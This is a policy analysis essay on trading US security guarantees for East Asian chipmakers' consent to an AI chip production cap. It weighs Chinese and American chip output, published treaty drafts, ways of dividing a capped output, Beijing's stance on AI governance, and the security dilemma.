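# US security guarantees as payment for an AI chip cap, and whether China would still join

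## The chip cap, the countries that must agree, and the objection

A chip cap is an agreed limit on the total computing power of the AI accelerators that manufacturers may make in a given period. AI accelerators are chips built to train or run large AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) dominate the market, and Huawei sells a Chinese rival called Ascend. Researchers who want to slow the development of the most capable AI systems have proposed several limits on computing hardware, including a worldwide cap on chip production. No governments have negotiated such a cap.

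The cap would need the consent of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which do most of the chip manufacturing. All three rely on the United States for protection, although Taiwan has no defence treaty with it. In exchange for their consent, the US government could offer security guarantees, which are promises to help defend them, made through treaties, public statements, arms supplies or the deployment of forces. But China also makes AI chips and would have to accept the cap too, and it sees US alliances in East Asia as aimed at itself. The guarantees that persuade the other three might therefore keep China out. Nobody has put such an offer to China, so any forecast of its answer has to be inferred from its conduct in other negotiations.

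### Why limit the chips

Developers have made AI models more capable mainly by spending more computation on training and by finding better algorithms. Computation is easier to govern than algorithms because it needs physical equipment. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Developers can increasingly spread one training run over several modest data centres instead of using a giant one, and a covert site may escape detection. The chip supply chain is narrow enough for inspectors to watch.

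A government or company with more chips could also train a forbidden model faster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the California nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives times for a training run of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Sixteen H100s, the data-centre AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, would need about two years. A thousand would need under twelve days, and 100,000 less than three hours.

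A workable cap must count computing power, since manufacturers could satisfy a limit on the number of chips by making fewer, faster ones. Scher and colleagues use the "H100-equivalent", which is 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. To compare chips that calculate with longer or shorter numbers, they multiply speed by bit length, which gives the H100 a score of 15,824. If manufacturers make nᵢ chips of type i in a year, and each scores pᵢ times as high as an H100, a cap of C requires Σnᵢpᵢ ≤ C. Under an illustrative cap of one million, manufacturers could make a million H100s, or 400,000 chips each 2.5 times as powerful.

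A limit on new AI chip production would not affect chips already installed, but chips typically stay in service for only a few years, so the limit would begin to bind fairly soon. The more serious gap is that it would not restrict improvements in algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that is right, holding hardware constant would slow progress without stopping it, which is why they combine their hardware limits with a ban on some kinds of AI research.

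### Who makes what

American firms lead in chip design, and Nvidia designs the large majority of AI accelerators. Fabrication, the printing of circuits onto silicon, is concentrated in Taiwan. The island makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips that AI requires, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026), and most of those come from one company, TSMC. Taiwanese firms also do much of the packaging, which joins processors to their memory. More than 300 chip companies work close together in Taiwan, a concentration that is hard to reproduce elsewhere. TSMC has planned six plants in Arizona, one of which was running in the spring of 2026.

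The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly enough to keep it busy. The American firm Micron is the third supplier. Japanese companies supply silicon wafers, light-sensitive coatings for fabrication, and many of the machines that apply those coatings and clean the wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. This makes the Netherlands as important to a cap as Japan, but it belongs to NATO and lies far from China, so the question of new guarantees arises mainly in East Asia.

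China has a smaller chip supply chain of its own, in which Huawei designs accelerators and SMIC makes them. In August 2025 the US House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) put Chinese output at a fraction of the American level. China also has leverage over chip production elsewhere, because its companies supply almost all of the world's gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. The Stimson Center notes that Chinese germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024.

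Because chip production has so many bottlenecks, a cap might work for a time even if some countries didn't join. If Taiwan alone limited its fabrication, world output would drop immediately. But customers would move their orders to Samsung and Intel, which also run advanced plants, so a cap meant to last for years also needs South Korea, Japan and the United States.

### The nearest published proposals

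The MIRI draft comes closest to a chip cap. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition against artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, move their accelerators to monitored sites and track every new chip from the factory onward. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would act by consensus. It could also choose to limit total annual production of AI chips, though the draft sets no figure. The limit would leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. It is meant to stop a member from stockpiling hardware, then leaving the treaty and racing ahead.

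For Taiwan, Scher and colleagues borrow an arrangement from nuclear arms control. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan could accept an AI treaty in the same way, so Beijing would not have to sign beside a government it does not recognise. Scher and colleagues list "security" once, alongside access to AI infrastructure, among the benefits that might persuade other states to join, but they do not say who would protect whom. The articles on governance, chip production, enforcement and withdrawal contain no promise to defend an ally.

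*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would restrict trade in chips but not their production. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that does not comply with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are essential participants. China would start outside the agreement and could gain access to chips by accepting verified safeguards. Belfield expects the allies to take part because they share American worries about Chinese capabilities and unsafe AI, and because of "alliance politics". The plan includes no new defence commitment and has little need for one, because it asks the producing allies to deny chips to a rival, not to make fewer.

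A third proposal would limit data centres rather than chip factories. The venture capitalist Albert Wenger, in *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* (2026), calls for a US-China agreement on how many gigawatts of additional data centres each may build. Such sites are visible to satellites and detectable by their heat and power use. Other nations would be invited to join and might be allowed to build more capacity for their own populations, but Wenger offers them no protection. His limit would reduce Taiwanese and Korean chip sales by lowering demand, but it could take effect without either government signing.

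In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" and delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two powers would take joint control of the supply of new chips and send auditors into the factories. He expects no trouble from the other chip-producing countries, which he calls "client states kept on very short leashes". They would later receive data centres, access to AI systems and a share of the wealth. These benefits do not include defence commitments. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the scenario, its writers put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

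*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier text that Andrea Miotti drafted with a co-author, has a misleadingly similar name. It would ban the development of AI systems above a certain amount of computing power, but it would not limit how many chips anyone makes.

None of these authors proposes a US security guarantee in exchange for an ally's consent. They expect the producing allies to follow Washington, share its fears, or want access to AI enough to agree.

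### What the United States already promises

Any new guarantee would come on top of existing ones, which differ a good deal from one ally to the next.

Under Article 5 of Japan's 1960 security treaty with the United States, each party recognises that an armed attack on either of them "in the territories under the administration of Japan" would endanger its own peace and safety, and declares that it would act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional provisions. This wording matters to China because Japan administers the Senkaku Islands, which China claims as the Diaoyu, and US governments have said publicly that Article 5 covers them. Article 6 allows American forces to use bases in Japan for Japan's security and for peace in the Far East.

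The mutual defence treaty with South Korea dates from October 1953, a few months after the Korean War armistice. Its Article 3 has nearly the same wording and covers an armed attack in the Pacific area on territory under either party's control. Neither treaty automatically commits the United States to war, because each leaves the decision to American constitutional processes. But American troops are stationed in both countries, so an attacker would probably be fighting the United States from the first day.

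Taiwan had a defence treaty too, signed in 1954. President Carter ended the treaty, which lapsed at the start of 1980, when he recognised the government in Beijing. Congress replaced it with the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which declares that the United States would regard any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, as a threat to the peace of the Western Pacific and "of grave concern". The act commits the United States to supply Taiwan with enough arms to defend itself and to maintain its capacity to resist force or coercion against the island, but does not oblige it to use that capacity. If a threat arises, the president must inform Congress, and the two decide together what to do.

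In a joint communiqué with Beijing on 17 August 1982, the Reagan administration stated that it did not seek a long-term policy of arms sales to Taiwan, that sales would not exceed the level of recent years in quality or quantity, and that it intended to reduce them gradually. A month earlier, it had privately given Taipei what became the Six Assurances: it had not set an end date for the sales, had not agreed to consult Beijing about them, had not agreed to revise the Taiwan Relations Act, had not changed its position on sovereignty over the island, would not mediate between the two sides, and would not press Taipei to negotiate. Reagan also wrote in an internal memorandum that any reduction in sales depended on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. Chinese officials cite the communiqué as a promise that the United States has broken, while American officials read it together with the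 assurances and that condition.

US governments have generally declined to say in advance whether they would fight if China attacked Taiwan, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. The uncertainty is meant to deter both a Chinese attack and a Taiwanese declaration of independence that could provoke one.

So a stronger guarantee could mean more troops or firmer wording for Japan and South Korea, while for Taiwan it could mean that the US gives up this ambiguity.

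### The objection in four premises

The case against paying for a chip cap with security guarantees runs as follows.

1. The cap fails without China.
2. The producing allies will want stronger US guarantees in return for accepting it.
3. Such guarantees harm China.
4. The harm exceeds what China gains from the cap.

Therefore China refuses.

Refusing the cap here means either rejecting it openly or signing it and producing more chips than it allows. The argument needs both of its last two premises, that the guarantees harm China and that this harm outweighs the benefit. States often accept agreements with parts they dislike because the rest is worth more to them, so harm alone would not show that China would refuse.

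The second premise is plausible. Under a cap, the producing allies would give up sales in an industry central to their economies, and Taiwan would lose some of the protection it gets from being indispensable to American chip buyers. Taipei also has recent grounds for suspicion. The Trump administration aimed to meet 40% of US demand for advanced chips from domestic production by the end of the president's term, and the Stimson Center finds that the administration's forceful approach lowered Taiwanese trust in the United States. Taiwan's government would probably want something firmer than goodwill before it limited chip production at Washington's request.

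The cap's design could add to these worries. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would give China a veto in the council that governs Taiwanese and Korean chip output. It would also let members, as a last resort, take military action against facilities that enable forbidden AI work, including over violations of the chip production rules. The draft bars members from using this power as a pretext for seizing territory, but Taiwan's leaders would surely ask who would enforce that ban against China, and the only candidate is the United States.

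The allies may, however, have less bargaining power than their factories suggest. If Washington threatened to withdraw its protection, they could try to defend themselves or rely on British or French nuclear weapons, but Belfield doubts that either would work. If he is right, the United States could get their consent by pointing to the guarantees they already have. It could also offer something else, such as money, tariff relief or access to AI systems. In a trade agreement of January 2026, Taiwanese companies committed to investing $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taipei agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit, without obtaining a defence treaty. But that deal moved some production abroad without limiting the total, so it is weak evidence about what Taiwan would want in return for accepting a cap.

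The second premise, that the producing allies would ask for protection and Washington would agree to provide it, is therefore likely enough to grant for the sake of argument. The objection then depends on whether a cap fails without China, whether promises to China's neighbours harm China, and whether that harm outweighs what China stands to gain.

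## Whether a cap needs China, and what China would gain from it

The objection assumes that a chip cap fails without China. China could respond in three ways. It could sign and keep its output within the limit. It could stay out but remain a small producer, because it lacks the tools and memory to make many more chips. Or it could stay out and expand until its output offset the production other countries had given up. Expansion would defeat the cap, but the other countries might tolerate a small holdout for some years, so whether the assumption holds depends largely on how fast China can increase its chip production.

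China might also sign and then cheat, but large-scale cheating would be hard. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that nobody can make frontier AI chips in a covert factory today, because the plant would be too large and complex to hide. If inspectors watched the known plants, a Chinese government that wanted to exceed the cap would have to do so more or less openly.

### How much China makes

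Feith's testimony to the US Senate, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), put Huawei's output for 2026 at 1 to 2% of the American total. His numbers come from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report published eight months earlier by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The institute forecast that American firms would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026. The B300, Nvidia's best chip at the time, has about 3.8 times the computing power of an H100. For Huawei, the institute quoted forecasts of 62,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis and 160,000 from Bloomberg. The American figure counts all American-designed chips, wherever they are made, so it includes much of the producing allies' output.

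The institute extrapolated the American number from Nvidia's 2025 revenue and prices, assuming that the stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3-fold during 2026. It then divided Nvidia's output by 0.63, the company's share of TSMC's advanced packaging, to include the other American designers.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, has since published a higher estimate for China. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, against 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia. Huawei's output would then be less than 4% of Nvidia's, with an upper bound of 6%. By the Institute for Progress' conversion, 880,000 H100-equivalents are about 232,000 B300-equivalents, almost 50% more than the Bloomberg forecast. Part of the difference probably comes from a new model, the Ascend 950PR, which makes up half of the chips in Epoch AI's count. It appears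 to use a slower and more readily available kind of memory than the high-bandwidth memory needed by the models in the older forecasts.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that American firms would make at least fifty times as much computing power as Chinese ones in 2026, up from at least twenty times in 2025. The estimates range from about 26 to 1, for Nvidia alone against Huawei, to more than 100 to 1. Other Chinese designers narrow the gap a little. The brokerage Bernstein put their combined 2025 output at half of Huawei's.

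Memory is the main constraint on Huawei's accelerator production, as Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) had already concluded in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of them in 2026. Only about 240,000 of that year's 1.5 million accelerators would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Even that figure may be too high, because Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet mass-producing it, and Huawei has not named its supplier.

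Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. The gap could narrow after that. Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 if, by the end of that year, Chinese factories process 2 million memory wafers a month and devote 30% of them to high-bandwidth memory, an assumption Epoch AI calls optimistic. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters, while admitting that supply could not keep up.

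All these figures measure theoretical speed, and Huawei's chips run slower in practice because their software is immature. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete the run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

### Starting without China

With China's share so small, the United States and its allies could stop most of the world's growth in computing power by themselves. If they held their output at about 25 million H100-equivalents a year, they would make roughly 75 million fewer in 2028 alone, based on Epoch AI's projection for Nvidia. China would add about 1 million that year. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even a complete halt to new chips is technically feasible because the supply chain is so narrow, though they do not address the politics. Belfield's plan for a joint US-allied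 project to develop AI puts agreements with adversaries in the fifth and final phase.

The allies could limit Chinese chip output without Beijing's signature by refusing to sell China chipmaking machines. Export controls already keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, but Chinese firms can still buy some previous-generation machines, called deep ultraviolet immersion tools. These include an ASML model that can print processors good enough for AI. The Institute for Progress wants to end those sales. Chinese toolmakers have no share of this market, and the institute cites an analyst who doubts that they will gain a meaningful one within ten years. The institute's aim is to maximise the American lead, but a ban would also limit Chinese output if China refused to sign a cap.

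A ceiling of this kind has drawbacks. Japanese and Dutch suppliers still sell China large quantities of equipment, as Feith complains, so the US would be asking Japan for another sacrifice. No inspectors would enter Chinese plants, and machines already installed would keep working. China could also retaliate. In 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its trade restrictions to firms at least half-owned by companies on its blacklist. According to Feith, the administration shelved the rule after China threatened to retaliate.

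A China outside the cap would also matter sooner than its small share suggests. A million H100-equivalents running together at 40% of their top speed could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in about 14 hours, if Belfield's figure of 2 × 10²⁵ operations is right. If algorithms keep tripling in efficiency every year, a million H100-equivalents made three years from now could do the work of 27 million today, which is about as many as the Institute for Progress expected all American firms to make in 2026.

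It would be more serious still if China expanded production while the cap held the American side back. In the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range, Huawei would make 15 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Without a cap, the American side would make at least 100 million that year, or about seven times as many. If a cap held the American side at 25 million, its lead would be less than two to one and might vanish soon afterwards. Chinese memory production is already growing quickly. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that third-quarter 2026 revenue at CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, was seven times what it had been a year earlier. Higher prices explain some of that increase, but the company's president also credited new capacity.

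China could add to its own output by smuggling chips. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's computing power, though ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* stresses that estimates of that total vary widely. In one scenario, the Institute for Progress assumes that smugglers divert 4% of American output. If that output were 25 million a year, they would divert another million, as much as China makes itself. A cap that tracked every chip would make smuggling harder, but scarcity would raise prices and make it more profitable. China could also stockpile, since a year of public negotiation over a cap would give its firms time to buy ahead, as they did with foreign memory before the 2024 controls.

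The hardest problem for a cap without China may be political opposition in Washington. Feith told the senators that the administration "rightly recognizes that America must win the AI race with China". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A president who asked Nvidia to stop growing while Huawei expanded would face that argument from his own party. He could reply that American firms would still outproduce China by about 25 to 1 in the first years, and that the cap would lapse if Chinese output rose past a set level. That reply might work for a short pause, but it would be a weak basis for a longer cap, since Beijing could end the cap whenever it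 liked by producing more chips.

So the premise is too strong. A cap could start without China and hold for perhaps three years, while Chinese firms remain short of memory. To last longer, it would need either China's consent or much tighter controls on machines. American politicians may also refuse to start a cap without China.

### Dividing the permitted output

China's gain from joining depends on how the negotiators divide the permitted output. Suppose the United States and its chip-producing allies now make 25 million H100-equivalents a year and China makes 1 million, figures rounded from Epoch AI's numbers for Nvidia and Huawei. Suppose also that the cap limits combined output to 26 million a year from 2026 through 2030.

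Under a freeze at current shares, the American side may make 25 million chips a year and China 1 million. Under equal ceilings, each may make 13 million. Under converging ceilings, the American limit starts at 25 million and falls by 3 million a year to 13 million, while the Chinese limit rises from 1 million to 13 million at the same rate.

China could not fill a ceiling of 13 million straight away, so its output depends on how fast its industry grows. If growth is slow, it makes 1 million a year from 2026 to 2030. If growth is fast, it makes 1 million a year through 2028, 5 million in 2029 and 15 million in 2030, unless a ceiling limits it. The fast-growth figures for 2028 and 2030 follow Epoch AI's projections, and the 2029 figure is a guess. Without a cap, the American side makes 25 million in 2026, 50 million in 2027 and 100 million a year from 2028 to 2030. Holding American output level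 after 2028 probably understates its growth.

| Five-year output, in millions of H100-equivalents | American side | China, slow growth | Ratio | China, fast growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 375 | 5 | 75 to 1 | 23 | 16 to 1 |
| Freeze at current shares | 125 | 5 | 25 to 1 | 5 | 25 to 1 |
| Equal ceilings | 65 | 5 | 13 to 1 | 21 | 3 to 1 |
| Converging ceilings | 95 | 5 | 19 to 1 | 21 | 4.5 to 1 |

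The freeze would write China's inferiority into a treaty. Whether it would still be better for China than no cap depends on how fast Chinese leaders expect their own industry to grow. If they expect slow growth, the freeze helps them, because it stops the American side from pulling further ahead and cuts its five-year advantage from 75:1 to 25:1. If they expect fast growth, they would do better without a cap. In 2030 alone, China would then trail by about 7:1 without a cap and by 25:1 with the freeze. China's government is spending heavily on chip plants, so it presumably expects fast growth, or at least will not sign away the chance of it.

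Equal ceilings favour China on either assumption. The American side would have to cut its production almost in half at once, while China would give up nothing until 2030, and then only 2 million H100-equivalents, so Washington would be unlikely to offer them. It might more easily accept a higher ceiling of 25 million for each side, because American firms would stop growing but would not have to shrink. With fast growth, China would trail by about 5 to 1 over the five years, still far better than with no cap.

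Converging ceilings look like the most promising compromise. On both growth paths, China makes as many chips as under equal ceilings, because it could not have used the larger early allowance that equal ceilings would give it. The American side makes 30 million more. The drawback for Beijing is that the largest American cuts come in the later years, by which time a new president may have taken office and withdrawn. Beijing would want some assurance against that, such as a right to leave or to raise its own output if the American side missed a reduction.

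China would care about more than how its chip numbers compare with America's. If its leaders fear losing control of advanced AI, they would see some value in a general slowdown even if it left China with a poor share of chips. If they mainly want AI for industry and economic growth, they may care more about having enough chips than about how many the Americans have. But the relative numbers under a freeze could be enough to make China refuse, even if Washington promised its allies nothing. So if China turned down a package containing both a freeze and new security guarantees, its refusal would not show that the guarantees were the reason.

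### Relief from export controls

Washington could also offer China access to foreign chips and chipmaking machines, which in theory could have as large an effect as a generous cap.

The Institute for Progress calculated how sales to China of Nvidia's B30A, a proposed chip with half the power of a B300, would affect the US lead in AI computing power. With exports banned and no smuggling, American companies would acquire 31 times as much computing power as Chinese ones in 2026. With smuggling, the ratio would fall to about 12. If China bought roughly a quarter of the chips Nvidia had planned to produce, the ratio would fall to 4 or slightly less. In the most extreme case, with other American designers selling too, China would acquire slightly more than the United States. The institute opposes the sales, and argues in a separate analysis that they would add to China's total computing power without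 slowing its effort to replace foreign chips.

Beijing has been less eager to buy American chips than these numbers suggest. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip with about the same processing speed as the H100 and better memory. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that the resulting rule would permit 900,000 H200-equivalents, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*. That is about as much computing power as Huawei will make in 2026. But Feith told the Senate that China had received none by April, and in November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders". Feith suggests that some officials in Beijing may want to force Chinese laboratories to use Huawei chips, while others may be waiting for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, or already getting better hardware by smuggling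 it or renting access abroad.

Relief on second-rate chips is therefore unlikely to win much from China. Chinese negotiators would probably place more value on the best chips, high-bandwidth memory, lithography machines and the right to have Chinese designs made at TSMC. The machines would be awkward for Washington to offer. They would help China reach its ceiling under the cap, but if China later left, it could use them to expand, and the United States would have given up its best means of limiting Chinese output from outside. Finished chips carry less risk because a seller can stop delivering them.

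American policy has moved the other way. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department published a rule with four main parts (经济观察报, *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？*, 2026). Overseas data centres now need a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, with 90 days' grace for existing customers. Exporters need new licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Foundries and packaging firms may no longer clear advanced chips for Chinese designers simply by certifying that each has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The rule also formally repealed the Biden administration's limits on the worldwide spread of AI chips.

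The foundry provision covers designs at 16 nanometres and below, so it affects Chinese chips for phones and cars as well as AI accelerators. Shares in Enflame, a Chinese accelerator designer, fell 20% on the day the rule took effect. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls, and threatened countermeasures if it persisted. The ministry's reaction is better evidence of what Beijing wants than the unfilled H200 orders. China can do without some American chips, but its companies still depend on foreign factories and rented computing power.

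### What Beijing has said and agreed to

The Chinese government has objected to technology controls for years, and the objection is part of its position on AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development, and unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called for more computing infrastructure around the world, more help for developing countries and a leading role for the United Nations. The plan also endorsed risk assessment and common safety standards, but proposed no limit on computing power. When Premier Li Qiang presented it, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

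A chip cap fits poorly with this programme. A two-power council that rationed the world's AI chips would exclude every other country from the decision, and a freeze at current shares would look to Chinese officials much like the export controls they already oppose. Equal or converging ceilings would be easier for them to defend at home. China might also want an allowance for developing countries, so that it did not appear to have joined the kind of exclusive group it had criticised.

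US-China talks have so far concerned risks and warnings. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York, and the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. Both governments then announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway'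 for advancing AI*, 2026). The summit left Taiwan and technology competition unresolved, and a delayed American arms package for Taiwan remained one source of friction (ChinaFile, *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit*, 2026).

Bessent had modest aims for the next meeting, in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they had also favoured "minimum guardrails" for superintelligence but "didn't get into the definition". On the same day, he said that he opposed strong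 regulation to control or suppress the technology and would not allow it. So far, Trump has在public refused limits more explicitly than Xi has.

The November chip rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, three days after its publication, and Xi met Trump anyway. Chinese officials were evidently willing to keep discussing AI risks while the United States tightened its chip controls. This is mildly encouraging for a cap, but it may only show that the talks required little of either side. A warning channel does not require China to give up any chips. Negotiators could also keep chips off the agenda of a risk dialogue, which they could not do when negotiating a chip cap.

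### Whether Beijing wants a slowdown

Much of the evidence suggests that China does not want a cap. Feith argues that China's pursuit of self-reliance long predates the recent chip controls and grows out of Communist Party strategy and fear of foreign dependence. If he is right, lifting the controls would not persuade Beijing to stop building its own chip industry. A cap would also conflict with China's domestic policy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 90% adoption by 2030. Meeting that target will take many more chips, mostly to run models rather than to train them, and a production cap would restrict both uses.

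People who think Beijing might accept limits point to a change in how Chinese elites talk about AI. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in 2024 that concern about catastrophic risks had spread from scientists to senior policy circles. In March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other prominent Chinese researchers joined Western colleagues in calling for red lines against AI systems that copy themselves or seek power without human approval. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, but at the same session he urged the country to master advanced chips.

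The two views can be reconciled, since Chinese leaders may well worry about uncontrolled AI and still conclude that the safest course is to catch up first. A country that is far behind has reason to suspect any proposal to stop, especially one from the country in the lead. It also has more to gain than the leading country from a limit that lets it close the gap.

Beijing's public statements don't show whether it would accept a cap that let its own production grow, because neither government has publicly proposed one. American officials could ask in the new dialogue, but they would first have to put chips on the agenda.

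## When a promise to an ally harms a third country

The third premise of the objection is that American guarantees to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would harm China. Some plainly would, but an ally can become safer without making China less safe. A radar in Japan that spots approaching ships and a missile there that can reach Beijing both make Japan safer, and China has far more reason to fear the missile. How much a guarantee harms China depends on what the United States promises, to whom, and how much protection the ally already had.

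### The security dilemma

Countries can frighten each other without meaning to. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) points out that a householder can bar the windows without alarming anyone but burglars, whereas the steps that make one state safer often make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its trade routes open, but a navy that strong could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. British leaders saw the new German fleet as a threat and tended to overlook that their own fleet threatened Germany.

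The severity of the dilemma depends partly on whether rivals can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a state can arm for defence alone and the dilemma almost disappears. Jervis defines defence as keeping the other side out of one's territory, so the most clearly defensive weapons are immobile ones, such as forts, along with systems that warn of an attack. Weapons with greater range and mobility are more threatening. Jervis notes that in the early 1970s the United States and Israel would have worried more if the Soviet Union had given Egypt long-range aircraft instead of short-range ones.

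It also matters whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis asks how much a state must spend on defence to offset each extra dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. Suppose the answer is 50 cents, and each side responds to the other's latest increase. An increase of $1 billion leads to a response of $500 million, then one of $250 million, and the increases shrink towards zero after adding up to about $2 billion. If the answer is $1.50, the responses are $1.5 billion, then $2.25 billion, and they keep growing.

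The security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive from defensive postures, which is roughly what European leaders believed in 1914. Jervis thinks that defence has been stronger in most periods, but that armies have carried weapons that serve both purposes. East Asia today is probably similar, because water protects Japan and Taiwan from invasion, while most of the region's ships, aircraft and missiles can attack as well as defend.

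Under nuclear deterrence, a shield against attack counts as an offensive weapon. Each side deters the other by being able to destroy the other's cities even after suffering an attack, so a country that could shield its own cities could threaten war with less fear of retaliation.

Promises to allies create a further problem, because the state that makes them may have to attack to keep them. Jervis gives the example of France between the wars, which had promised to protect countries in eastern Europe. Ideally, its army would have been strong enough to invade Germany while German troops were fighting in the east, but too weak to defeat Germany if it was only defending itself. He thinks this balance is very hard to achieve. A guarantor that wants no territory may therefore still buy weapons that look aggressive.

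Jervis's account fits Taiwan less well than Japan or South Korea. The security dilemma arises between states that would both accept the status quo if they could trust each other. But Beijing regards Taiwan as its own territory and wants to change the island's status. Mines off Taiwan's beaches would not threaten Shanghai, but they would still make it harder for China to invade, an option Beijing wants to have. Choosing weapons that are more defensive can reduce the harm a guarantee to Taiwan does to China, but cannot remove it.

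### Which guarantees cost China most

The table below ranks seven kinds of guarantee by how much they harm third countries, from least to most. The order is a judgement based on Jervis's two variables and on Chinese statements and past reactions. Nobody has measured the harm. For the first six, the recipient is assumed to be Japan or South Korea.

| Rank | Guarantee | Main reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
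| 1 | Restated treaty clause | Adds no weapons and no obligation that Beijing did not already expect |
| 2 | Short-range anti-ship missiles | Can stop an invasion fleet but cannot reach far into China |
| 3 | New bases or access to them | Threaten little when empty, but could receive offensive forces quickly |
| 4 | Missile defence | Could weaken China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack |
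| 5 | Long-range strike weapons | Could hit Chinese missiles and command posts, which rewards striking first |
| 6 | US nuclear weapons on allied soil | Could do the same with far greater destruction and little warning |
| 7 | New treaty with Taiwan | Would treat the island as a state and commit the US to fight for it |

Even restating an existing promise to an ally can anger people in a third country. After the Japanese government nationalised the disputed Senkaku Islands in 2012, the United States repeated that its treaty with Japan covered them. Many people in China mistook this long-standing position for a new one and reacted angrily.

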